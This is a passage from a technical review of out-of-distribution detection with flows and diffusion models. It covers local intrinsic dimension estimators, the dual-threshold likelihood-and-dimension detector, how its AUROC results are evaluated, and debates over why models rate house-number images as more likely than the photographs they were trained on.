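Kamkari and colleagues checked both estimators on data of known dimension. The lollipop dataset lies in the plane and consists of a filled disc, a line and an isolated point, with dimensions 2, 1 and 0. Flows and diffusion models both recovered these values except near the edges of the pieces.

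They also built five datasets with 800 coordinates and true dimensions of 50, 80, 100, 160 and 200, by drawing Gaussian vectors with that many entries and repeating the entries. The average estimate stayed at the true dimension over a range of thresholds τ, and local PCA gave a threshold in that range.

These cases are easy because each of the five datasets is flat and has a single dimension, so every direction either is wide or has no thickness. Images are harder, since Guth and colleagues found almost every dimension in their photographs, depending on the image and the scale.

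The score-matrix estimator did much worse in a later paper from the same group, *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024). They ran it without calibration, using the settings its inventors proposed, on a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional data in 800 coordinates. Its average error was 715, because it estimated a dimension close to the ambient 800 for nearly every point. It also failed to rank the points correctly, with a concordance index of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

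Calibration can't fix this if local PCA is wrong, because the model is calibrated to local PCA's average estimate. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested local PCA with 200 neighbours on 900-dimensional data in 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The method's average error was 891, so it estimated the dimension at about 9.

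The true LID of real images is unknown, and estimates of it disagree. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites score-based figures of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and notes that an older neighbour-based method severely underestimates such values. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that, on images, the score-matrix estimator gives very different results from established estimators. They suggest the detector works anyway because it needs only the ranking of images by LID. That defence is reasonable if the error shifts all estimates alike, but weaker if τ is badly chosen, because that can change the ranking, as the two images with the same volume term showed.

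One way to avoid a fixed threshold is to compare the singular values with one another. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) estimates LID from their ratios, which proved more effective and robust than their differences.

### Computing cost

Both estimators are slow. For a 32 by 32 colour image, J has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, and the time to find its singular values grows with the cube of the ambient dimension. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues argued that building the full Jacobian is feasible for restricted designs such as Glow but impractical for modern flow-matching models. These are continuous flows, so generating an image takes many passes through a large network, and each column of J must be computed through all of them.

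The objection applies to the Jacobian, not to every way of measuring LID. Bomatter and colleagues train their own flow on straight-line mixtures of an image and Gaussian noise, for which a simple formula converts the learned velocity into a score. Score-based estimators can therefore also be used with these models, although computing the score matrix also takes a lot of compute.

A cheaper option is FLIPD, the estimator that *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* introduced. That paper gives the time needed for one image:

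| Input | Score matrix | FLIPD |
|---|---|---|
| Grey image, 28 by 28 | 1.6 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| Colour image, 32 by 32 | 10.8 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Compressed image in Stable Diffusion, 16,384 numbers | more than 9,000 seconds | 0.20 seconds |

At 10.8 seconds per image, estimating local intrinsic dimension for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 30 hours. The detector's 2024 results come from the slower estimators because FLIPD had not yet appeared.

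### FLIPD

FLIPD, like LIDL, relies on the slope of the log noisy density against log s, which is LID − d for noise of small standard deviation s. LIDL measures this slope by fitting a line through densities at several noise levels. FLIPD gets it at a single noise level from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise spreads it out:

LID(x) ≈ d + s² (tr ∇score(x) + ‖score(x)‖²)

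The score is that of the noisy density, ∇score is the matrix of the score's derivatives, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For a variance-preserving model that shrinks images by a factor ψ, s² becomes 1 − ψ², and the score is the model's score at ψx.

The common component of the earlier mixture, a disc of width 1 and thickness 10⁻⁷, shows why this works. At its centre the score is zero, and each direction of width w subtracts s²/(w² + s²) from the ambient dimension of 3. With s = 0.01, the thin direction subtracts almost exactly 1 and each wide one 0.0001, so the estimate is 1.9998. With s = 10, all three directions are narrow compared with the noise, and the estimate is 0.02. The noise level s therefore has the same role as τ, and the user still has to choose it.

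FLIPD estimates the trace with random probes, as likelihood software does, and needs no singular values. It uses 50 probes for small images and one for Stable Diffusion. Leung and colleagues proved that the formula holds in the limit of small noise. On the 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional mixture where the score-matrix method failed, FLIPD had an average error of 14 but ranked the points perfectly.

FLIPD was less reliable on images. On synthetic data, the noise level could be chosen automatically by finding where the estimate levels off. The same method gave average LIDs of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST with fully connected networks, but it failed with the convolutional networks that more complex images require, so the researchers set the level by hand. The LID rankings still matched compressed file sizes well. In tests for *FiGuRO* (2026), a newer estimator, FLIPD's estimates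 stayed too high at low noise. The researchers attribute part of this overestimation to simple networks that can't fit complicated manifolds.

### Errors that remain with a perfect score

Some errors come from the formula itself. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, calculated them for flat manifolds, assuming an exact score. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and noise of variance 0.02, the estimate for a point 10 standard deviations from the centre is 2.9 instead of 1. This error matters less for the paradox, since images of house numbers have high density and a likelihood threshold would reject a point so far out anyway. Estimates are too low near the edge of a uniform distribution and too high when another manifold lies close by. For two parallel lines one unit apart, the estimate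 at a point on either line can be as high as 1.56.

Less noise reduces these errors. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, proved that on smooth manifolds the error of the exact formula shrinks in proportion to s². But less noise also leaves fewer training points close enough to inform the estimate. For k-dimensional data and n samples, the best achievable mean squared error from sampling is proportional to 1/(n sᵏ). If k is 10, halving s cuts the formula's error to a quarter but multiplies the squared sampling error by 1,024. This limit applies to estimating the dimension of the data, but the detector needs the dimension of the model's distribution, so the limit may overstate the difficulty for OOD detection.

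### Negative estimates and high dimensions

FLIPD sometimes returns a negative dimension, which Osada lists among its flaws. Seo and colleagues prove that the exact formula equals a weighted average of squared distances from x to the data, divided by s², so it can't be negative. A negative value must therefore come from the learned score or the random probes.

Small errors in the network can make the estimate negative, because FLIPD adds up contributions from every direction. Suppose an image with 3,072 coordinates has an LID of 100. Each of the 2,972 thin directions should contribute −1. If the network makes them contribute −1.05 on average, the estimate is 3,072 − 3,121, or −49.

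Osada's method, LHSD, avoids the sum. It uses the matrix of second derivatives of the log density, whose eigenvalues are near zero in directions along the manifold and large in directions off it. A smooth filter turns the small eigenvalues into 1 and the large ones into 0, and the filtered values add up to the LID, so a small error in a large eigenvalue doesn't change the result. The table gives average errors in 3,072 dimensions. The mixtures contain data of dimension 10, 80 and 200, and the results for FLIPD and the score matrix use the noise level that worked best for each.

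| Data | Local PCA | Score matrix | FLIPD | LHSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, dimension 900 | 891 | 2,171 | 8 | 12 |
| Curved, dimension 900 | 891 | 2,171 | 783 | 19 |
| Flat mixture | 78 | 2,949 | 256 | 5 |
| Curved mixture | 74 | 2,986 | 1,241 | 5 |

FLIPD does well only on the flat data with a single dimension. LHSD needs a clear gap between small and large eigenvalues. Osada found this gap in all nine synthetic datasets he examined, but he leaves open whether a diffusion model trained on real images reproduces the true eigenvalues well enough to give the right count.

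## The dual-threshold detector and its reported results

Kamkari and colleagues accept an image as in-distribution only if a trained model gives it both a high likelihood and a high LID. The detector works with an ordinary flow or diffusion model and doesn't change how the model is trained.

### The rule

The detector takes an image x and two thresholds, ψ_L for the log-likelihood and ψ_LID for the dimension.

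1. Compute log p(x). If it is below ψ_L, reject the image.
2. Otherwise, estimate LID(x). If it is below ψ_LID, reject the image.
3. Otherwise, accept the image.

An image that fails step 1 lies where the model's density is low. One that fails step 2 is the paradoxical case, where the density is high but extends in few directions. An image that reaches step 3 has high density in many directions, so on the geometric account the region around it holds a substantial share of the probability. Estimating LID takes much longer than computing the likelihood, so estimating it only for images that pass step 1 saves time.

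The geometric account also suggests a single score. For Gaussian components with width σ and thickness ε, as in the three-dimensional mixture,

log mass = log density + LID × log(σ/ε) + constant

In base-10 logarithms, the disc gains 7 from its extra dimension and the rod gains 1 from its higher density. The disc therefore leads by 6, which is the correct millionfold difference in mass. Using this sum on images requires knowing σ/ε, which sets how much density one dimension offsets. If σ/ε is 10, one dimension offsets a tenfold difference in density, and if it is 256, a 256-fold difference. Two thresholds avoid the need to choose σ/ε, but they also remove the trade-off, so the detector rejects an image that falls just below one threshold however far it exceeds the other.

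### Three images and a Fashion-MNIST model

Kamkari illustrates the rule with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and three kinds of input.

The first is pure noise, in which each of the 784 pixels takes a random value from 0 to 255. Such images have an entropy of 8 bits per dimension, so no model can average fewer than 8 on them. The 2018 Glow averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on unseen clothing, where lower figures mean higher likelihood. Noise therefore fails almost any likelihood threshold that clothing passes, and the detector rejects it without estimating its LID.

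The second is a handwritten digit from MNIST. Digits averaged 1.833 bits per dimension under the same Glow, so a digit easily passes a minimum-likelihood threshold. The decision then depends on the LID estimate. If the model's density extends in fewer directions around the digit than around clothing, it falls below ψ_LID and the detector rejects the digit.

The third is an unseen picture of a coat from Fashion-MNIST. Its likelihood and LID are both ordinary for clothing, so the detector accepts it.

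A plain shirt in a single shade is a harder case, although it belongs to the training distribution. Guth and colleagues found that the photographs with the highest density also had the lowest local dimension. If clothing behaves the same way, the plainest garments have the highest likelihoods and the lowest LIDs, so raising ψ_LID to catch more digits also rejects more of those garments.

### Experiments and main results

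Kamkari and colleagues paired datasets of the same format, because a model accepts images of only one size. They tested models trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST on other greyscale datasets, and models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN on other colour datasets. They used spline flows instead of Glow, as well as variance-preserving diffusion models, and evaluated 32,768 points from each dataset.

The table gives the AUROCs for four of the tasks in their main comparison.

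| Training data / unseen data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, dual threshold | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The detector corrects both reversals that Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018, and it performs no worse than likelihood when the training data are the simpler dataset. It is better than likelihood at separating CIFAR-10 from CelebA but still weak, as it is for other pairs of similar datasets.

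The flow and the diffusion model estimate LID in different ways but give similar results, which makes it less likely that the gains come from a quirk of one estimator. But Kamkari and colleagues calibrated both estimators with local PCA, so an error in that calibration would affect both.

### The baselines and what they need

Kamkari and colleagues compared the detector with several others, some of which use information from outside the trained model.

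**Compression correction**, which Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs an image compressor. Its score is

−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, and a high score means that the image is probably OOD. The 2018 Glow needed about 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,340 for an average house number. Suppose the compressor needs 15,000 bits for the photograph and 10,000 for the house number. The scores are then about −4,360 and −2,660, and the house number correctly gets the higher one. The compressor is a fixed model that assigns short codes to simple images, so this is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model.

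**Likelihood ratios** need a second trained model, and Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on other OOD images.

**The gradient norm** is the length of the vector ∇ log p(x), which the trained model provides. The density changes quickly near a narrow peak, so the norm is large there.

A reconstruction-error detector adds noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The reconstruction should be less accurate for images unlike the training data.

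An autoencoder compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. The normalized autoencoder is a generative model that treats the reconstruction error as the negative log density, up to a constant, and its training raises the error on images that the model itself would generate. Because this is a different kind of model from those used by the dual-threshold detector, a difference in their results could come from the scoring rule, the model or both. Kamkari and colleagues claim to match or surpass the state of the art only among detectors built on the same models, which excludes the normalized autoencoder.

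The dual-threshold detector outperformed reconstruction error on five of eight tasks. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scored 0.944 and reconstruction scored 0.876. That lead may depend on the implementation, because *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) ran a reconstruction baseline on the same pair with its own diffusion model, and that baseline also scored 0.944.

Reconstruction error has a weakness much like that of likelihood. Javid and colleagues prove that, for the best possible denoiser of the training distribution P, the average error on unseen images from Q minus the average error on images from P is

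U(Q) − U(P) + (β⁴/α²) E_Q[‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²]

α and β scale the image and the noise, and p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy images from P and Q. U is the error that remains even with a denoiser designed for the dataset in question, so it measures how hard the images are to denoise. The last term comes from using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. If the unseen images are much easier to denoise, U(Q) − U(P) can be negative enough to outweigh the last term, and the denoiser then reconstructs unseen images more accurately than familiar ones. U plays a similar role to entropy in the identity of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, and the last term plays a similar role to the mismatch between Q and the model.

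### An AUROC for two thresholds

Varying a detector's single threshold traces one curve of true against false positive rates. With two thresholds, different pairs of values can produce the same false positive rate with different true positive rates, so the plot can be a thick band with no well-defined area under it. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Verify when Uncertain* for a two-threshold detector of language model hallucinations.

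Kamkari and colleagues take the upper edge of the band. Liu and Zhu define that edge more generally in *On the consistent estimation of optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) curve*. One operating point dominates another if its false positive rate is no higher, its true positive rate is no lower, and the two points differ. The optimal curve for a set of classifiers is the Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other point dominates.

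Suppose one pair of thresholds accepts 95% of clothing and 20% of digits. A second pair, with a stricter ψ_LID and a looser ψ_L, accepts 95% of clothing and 8% of digits, and a third accepts 97% of clothing and 9% of digits. The second pair dominates the first, so the first is dropped. Neither the second nor the third dominates the other, so both stay on the frontier. Kamkari and colleagues evaluated up to 500,000 pairs of thresholds in this way and computed the area under the frontier. If all 65,536 points from two datasets had different likelihoods and LIDs, there would be about 4.3 billion possible pairs, so 500,000 would be a small share.

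Setting ψ_LID so low that every image passes turns the detector into a plain likelihood threshold, and setting ψ_L very low turns it into a plain LID threshold. Both single-score curves are therefore among the candidates, so the frontier can't fall below either. Every dual-threshold AUROC in the results table is at least as high as that of the better score alone, apart from small errors from sampling the threshold pairs.

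Computing any AUROC requires labels that mark which images are OOD. With one score, the ranking is fixed before the labels are used, so they only serve to measure how well it performs. Building a frontier also uses the labels to choose which threshold to tighten and which to loosen, separately for each pair of datasets. The area under a frontier also doesn't equal the probability that a random in-distribution image outranks a random OOD image, because there is no single ranking. The detector may accept an image at one point on the frontier and reject it at another where it accepts more images overall.

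A detector that uses only likelihood can also gain from two thresholds, accepting images whose likelihood lies between them. Either threshold can be switched off, so the detector's frontier AUROC is at least the larger of the single-threshold AUROC and one minus that value. The table compares this lower bound, calculated from the published likelihood results, with the published results of the dual-threshold detector.

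| Training data / unseen data | Flow, two-sided likelihood (minimum) | Flow, dual threshold | Diffusion, two-sided likelihood (minimum) | Diffusion, dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.760 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.609 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.648 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

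If labels were available to choose the thresholds, likelihood alone would do about as well as the dual-threshold detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the most stable case of the paradox. Most of the jump from 0.064 to 0.944 therefore comes from rejecting images whose likelihood is too high, which the detector does indirectly through LID. LID helps most clearly on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST with the diffusion model.

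A two-sided rule fixed in advance can do much worse than its frontier. For example, Kim and Yoon's single-image typicality test performed well below plain likelihood on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

Searching many threshold pairs can also inflate the result by chance, but this effect is small. Xue and colleagues prove that if someone chooses among T₁ values of one threshold and T₂ of the other, using n labelled examples of each class, then with high probability the AUROC on new data is lower by at most 2ε, where

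ε = √((log T₁ + log T₂) / n)

For 500,000 pairs and 32,768 independent images of each kind, 2ε is 0.04. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the 32,768 points can't all be different test images. With n = 10,000, 2ε is 0.07. Both values are too small to explain the improvement from 0.063 to 0.936.

The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same two distributions. Xue and colleagues chose thresholds on labelled validation questions and measured the AUROC on a separate test set, and the thresholds transferred well to different questions from the same source. The equivalent for OOD detection would be to choose thresholds on one half of SVHN and test on the other. That test would not be enough for a user, because the next unfamiliar image may come from a source that nobody has sampled.

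### Likelihood and LID on their own

Kamkari and colleagues also reported results for LID without a likelihood threshold on four flow tasks. It scored 0.951 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With the datasets swapped, it scored 0.006 for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and 0.014 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

LID therefore fails as completely as likelihood does, but in the cases that likelihood handles well. When the training images are digits and the unfamiliar images are clothing, the model's LID is higher around the clothing image than around the digit in more than 99% of pairs, so a minimum-LID threshold accepts clothing and rejects digits.

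In the published tables, the combined AUROC equals the better of the two single-score AUROCs on all four tasks. It is 0.951 and 0.936 where LID works, and it matches the likelihood result where LID fails. The same is true of the corresponding four diffusion tasks, so LID alone must have scored 0.912 and 0.944 on the two that show the paradox. To the three decimals reported, using both thresholds did not improve on the better single threshold in any of the eight tasks.

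These tasks could hardly show a benefit from using both thresholds, because each contains only one kind of unfamiliar image. Suppose that half of the unfamiliar images are noise, with lower likelihood than all the training images but higher LID, and half are simple pictures with higher likelihood but lower LID. Each score alone ranks one half perfectly and the other half backwards, so its AUROC is 0.5. The dual-threshold rule rejects both halves and has an AUROC of 1. A test on such a mixture, with one pair of thresholds for all the images, would directly measure the rule's advantage. CIFAR-10 against CelebA is not among the four ablation tasks, so the 0.655 on that pair may come from LID alone or from the combination.

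The ablation also includes the gradient norm, a natural alternative because it is related to LID. For a typical sample from a Gaussian region of thickness ε, each thin direction adds about 1/ε² to the squared length of the gradient, and the wide directions add almost nothing. The squared length is therefore about (d − LID)/ε². In the mixture, the rod has two thin directions and the disc has one, so a typical gradient near the rod is 1.4 times as long as one near the disc.

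But the gradient norm depends on thickness as much as on dimension. If two regions in 3,072 dimensions are equally thick, and one has 2,500 thin directions and the other 2,900, the squared gradient is 16% larger in the second region. Making that region 8% thicker removes the difference. An estimate of LID that counts singular values above a threshold takes more compute, but it doesn't change when the thickness changes by 8%, unless some of the values lie close to the threshold.

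### Fixing both thresholds in advance

A user who has only training data can set each threshold from held-out images of the same kind. For example, setting each threshold at the 2.5th percentile of its score on the held-out images limits false alarms to about 5% of new images from the same source. The rate would be close to 5% if the simplest images failed the LID threshold and the most complicated ones failed the likelihood threshold, since few images would fail both.

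The user can only roughly estimate, from the published AUROC, how many unfamiliar images this setting catches. If the LIDs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.936 would mean that a LID threshold with 5% false alarms rejects about 69% of SVHN's house numbers. Splitting the 5% between two thresholds lowers the figure to about 58%, because the likelihood threshold uses half of the allowed false alarms and catches almost no house numbers. A user who expected noise instead of house numbers would want to give the likelihood threshold a larger share. On the frontier, this choice is made with labels, separately for each unseen dataset.

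One way to avoid the choice is to combine likelihood and LID into one score. The user finds the percentile of an image's likelihood among held-out images, does the same for its LID, and uses the lower percentile as the score. Accepting images whose score exceeds a cut-off is a dual-threshold rule with both thresholds at the same percentile, and varying the cut-off gives an ordinary AUROC.

The published results give a minimum for that AUROC. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a LID percentile of u, as a fraction. A share u of in-distribution images have a lower LID percentile, and a share u have a lower likelihood percentile than u, so at least 1 − 2u of them beat the image on both. With LID alone, 1 − u of them would beat it. The gap between the AUROC and 1 can therefore at most double. For a better single score with an AUROC of A, the combined score has an AUROC of at least 2A − 1:

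- For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, 0.936 becomes at least 0.872.
- For the flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, 0.987 becomes at least 0.974.
- For the diffusion model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, 0.912 becomes at least 0.824.

The same rule works in both directions without OOD labels, which neither likelihood nor LID can do alone. The detector therefore keeps its main advantage despite the objection to its AUROC, although the guaranteed figures are lower. The bound is not very informative for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the frontier reaches only about 0.65.

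A weighted sum of the two scores would not work as well. DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues propose, adds two scores after standardising each one on in-distribution images, so that its mean there is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the scores rise by Δ₁ and Δ₂ on average for OOD images and have a correlation ρ on in-distribution images, then a sum with weights γ and 1 − γ separates the two groups by

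[γΔ₁ + (1 − γ)Δ₂] / √(γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)ρ)

in units of its standard deviation. With equal weights and both shifts equal to 2, the separation is 2.8 if the scores are uncorrelated and 2 if they are identical. But for a flow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROCs of 0.063 and 0.936 correspond to shifts of about −2.2 for likelihood and +2.2 for LID on normal curves, and an equal-weight sum cancels them. Keeping the lower percentile avoids this, because a high likelihood can't make up for a low LID.

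DUO's two scores are better suited to being added together. One is reconstruction error, and the other measures how much the diffusion model's internal features change when the noisy image changes slightly. To compute the second, Javid and colleagues perturb the noisy image in 32 random directions, record the changes in one layer, and sum the three largest eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. They choose the layer that best distinguishes training images from rotated and flipped copies, and they set the weight for combining the two scores from in-distribution images alone. Because the scores are added, DUO has a single score and an ordinary AUROC. Its design uses no OOD images.

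The table sets its results beside the 2024 figures for the dual-threshold detector with a diffusion model.

| Training data / unseen data | Dual threshold, 2024 | Reconstruction error, 2026 | DUO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.648 | 0.642 | 0.872 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

DUO had the highest average over 12 pairs of datasets, at 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the next best detector and 0.817 for reconstruction error. But on CIFAR-100 against CelebA it scored 0.544, while a detector called DiffPath scored 0.887. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 10.8 seconds for the score-matrix estimate of LID in the 2024 timings, though the hardware may differ.

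These columns are not a controlled comparison, because the diffusion models differ. Javid and colleagues reported scores of 0.545, 0.599 and 0.635 for plain likelihood on the three pairs, while Kamkari and colleagues reported 0.064, 0.360 and 0.996. Javid and colleagues also did not compare against the dual-threshold detector. To test whether LID still helps beside these newer scores, researchers would have to run both detectors on the same diffusion models, with ψ_L and ψ_LID fixed before they see any unfamiliar images.

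## Is the model well fitted where the paradox appears?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the paradox to estimation error, while Kamkari and colleagues reject what they call the poor-fit explanation. But both groups regard the model's high density on house numbers as an error, and both accept that this error can involve almost no probability mass.

The two accounts differ on how much of the distribution the model gets wrong. On the geometric account, a model can approximate the data well everywhere except in a thin region with negligible mass. Zhang and colleagues accept that this can happen, but add that the bias of existing models may affect a non-negligible share of the probability. So the dispute is about how well the model fits its ordinary images as well as house numbers.

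### Replacing photographs with the model's own samples

When a CIFAR-10 model assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, it may give house numbers too much density, or it may give the photographs too little because it fits them badly. To rule out the second cause, Kamkari and colleagues replaced the test photographs with images generated by the model. These images follow the model's own distribution, so the model can't misfit them, and the KL(P ‖ p_θ) term in the entropy identity is zero.

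The table gives AUROCs for real test images and for the model's own samples. The detector kept the LID settings that Kamkari and colleagues had calibrated on training images.

| Model | Training data / unseen data | Real images, likelihood | Own samples, likelihood | Own samples, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.950 |
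| Flow | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.426 | 0.602 |
| Flow | MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.999 |
| Diffusion | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.240 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.120 | 0.688 |
| Diffusion | MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

If a poor fit to the photographs caused the reversal, replacing them with the model's own samples should have weakened it. The reversal became stronger, so Kamkari and colleagues count the result against that explanation.

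The result is good evidence that misfit on the photographs isn't needed for the paradox. It doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose main claim is about the density on house numbers. That density is the same in both versions of the test, and the second version doesn't use the true CIFAR-10 distribution.

The last column shows less about the detector than it seems to, because where likelihood scores 0.000, an upper limit on likelihood alone would separate the two sets perfectly. Still, the 0.987 must come almost entirely from LID. The estimated LID is therefore lower around house numbers than around the diffusion model's own samples in nearly every pair, as the geometric account predicts.

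For diffusion models, the test removes the mismatch only approximately. Kamkari and colleagues generated images with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, but computed likelihoods along the deterministic path. Karczewski and colleagues point out that these two procedures define slightly different distributions when the score is learned. They computed likelihoods both ways for 512 samples from each of two CIFAR-10 models and found correlations of 0.996 and 0.999. The two likelihoods therefore rank samples almost identically, although one could still differ from the other by a constant.

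### The low likelihood of a model's own samples

The same experiment produced the best evidence that some of these models fit badly. If a model matched the data, its samples and the test images would have the same AUROC against any third dataset. For the flow trained on MNIST, the AUROC against clothing images is 1.000 for real digits and 0.007 for generated digits.

These two figures limit how often a generated digit can have a higher likelihood than a real one. When it does, any clothing image must have either a lower likelihood than the generated digit, which happens in 0.7% of pairs, or a higher likelihood than the real digit, which almost never happens. Generated digits therefore have the higher likelihood in fewer than 1% of comparisons with real ones. A single likelihood threshold could separate real digits from generated ones with more than 93% accuracy, so the model's distribution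 barely overlaps with the data.

A model can have this fault and still achieve a good average likelihood. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and the model learns a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. This error lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.012 bits per dimension. Yet real data usually lie closer to the model's centre than the model's own samples do, so in 99.6% of pairs of a real data point and a model sample, the real point has the higher likelihood.

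In this example the model spreads its probability too widely. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect this from maximum-likelihood training, which favours overly spread-out solutions when data are finite. The objective heavily penalises a model that gives almost no density to a real image, but only slightly penalises a little extra spread.

The CIFAR-10 flow looks better by this measure. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs, so it can roughly stand in for real CIFAR-10 images. The flow's own samples score 0.426 against CIFAR-100, not far below the 0.521 of real CIFAR-10 images, while the diffusion model's samples score only 0.120. The flow therefore supports the geometric account more strongly, because its samples and test images have similar likelihoods, both far below those of house-number images.

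The result may also depend on the model and the data preparation. Zhang and colleagues treated a CIFAR-10 Glow as a true distribution. It averaged 3.45 bits per dimension on its own samples, close to the 2018 Glow's 3.464 on real test photographs. Its samples scored 0.96 against CelebA, while those of the 2024 spline flow scored 0.239. Kamkari and colleagues used a cropped version of CelebA, so the two scores may not be comparable.

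Kamkari and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for flows, based on Schirrmeister and colleagues' analysis of Glow's scales. Real images, whether in-distribution or not, map to values very close to zero at the early scales, where the Gaussian density is highest. But for a generated image, those values are sampled from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so its likelihood is lower.

A latent coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.72 bits more on average than one that is always zero. If half of a colour image's 3,072 coordinates had a standard deviation of 1 instead of always being zero, the log-likelihood of generated images would be about 1,100 bits lower, a third of the 2018 log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

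This explanation implies that the flow is misfitted, because a well-fitted flow would map real images to latent values with a standard deviation of 1 at every scale. It also doesn't cover diffusion models, which have no such latent scales. Kamkari and colleagues call the low likelihood of diffusion samples an open question.

### Two tables that disagree

Kamkari and colleagues report the diffusion results on generated samples in two tables, and the figures conflict. One table uses 32,768 points per dataset. The other uses subsamples of 512 because it compares more detectors, some of which are slow. The AUROCs below are for likelihood alone.

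| Samples from a diffusion model trained on | Unseen data | Larger evaluation | Subsamples of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.000 | 0.843 |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.000 | 0.777 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.806 |

Chance can't explain the difference between the two evaluations in the first three rows. An AUROC of 0.843 estimated from 512 images of each kind has a standard error of at most 0.016, so the true value can't be near zero. The evaluations must differ in something besides size, such as the generated images or the likelihood settings.

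The conflict between the tables matters for the claim that MNIST models have a hidden version of the paradox. If 0.843 is correct, generated digits usually rank above clothing, and only the flow supports the claim. The results for the two original cases, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, don't depend on which table is right.

### Partly trained models

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found that more training often increases detection failures, whereas it should usually reduce them if poor fit were the cause. They trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the training data) on each of five colour and four greyscale datasets, and compared the final models with versions saved between epochs 1 and 150.

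Their main score uses the gradient of the log-likelihood instead of the likelihood itself. For each layer of the network, they compute the gradient of an image's log-likelihood with respect to the layer's weights and take the logarithm of the gradient's squared length. They fit a Gaussian to each layer's values on held-out in-distribution images. An image is suspicious if its values are improbable under these Gaussians. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

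| Training data / unseen data | Partly trained | Epochs | After 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 10 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.865 | 100 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.541 | 100 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | 0.589 | 100 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet / SVHN | 0.895 | 40 | 0.999 |

Partial training did better in most of the colour comparisons, usually by small margins, but much worse in the last two rows. The best stopping point ranged from epoch 1 to epoch 150, depending on the dataset. Choosing among ten saved models gives partial training an advantage over a single final model, and a user without OOD images would not know which saved model to choose.

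In one example from Montazeran and Köthe that uses likelihood itself as the score, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.631 against photographs of traffic signs after 50 epochs and 0.550 when fully trained. They attribute the decline to a growing overlap between the supports of the two distributions. But a flow gives every image positive density at every stage of training, so its support never changes. The overlap they measured, which rose from 0.836 to 0.864, was between the two histograms of likelihoods.

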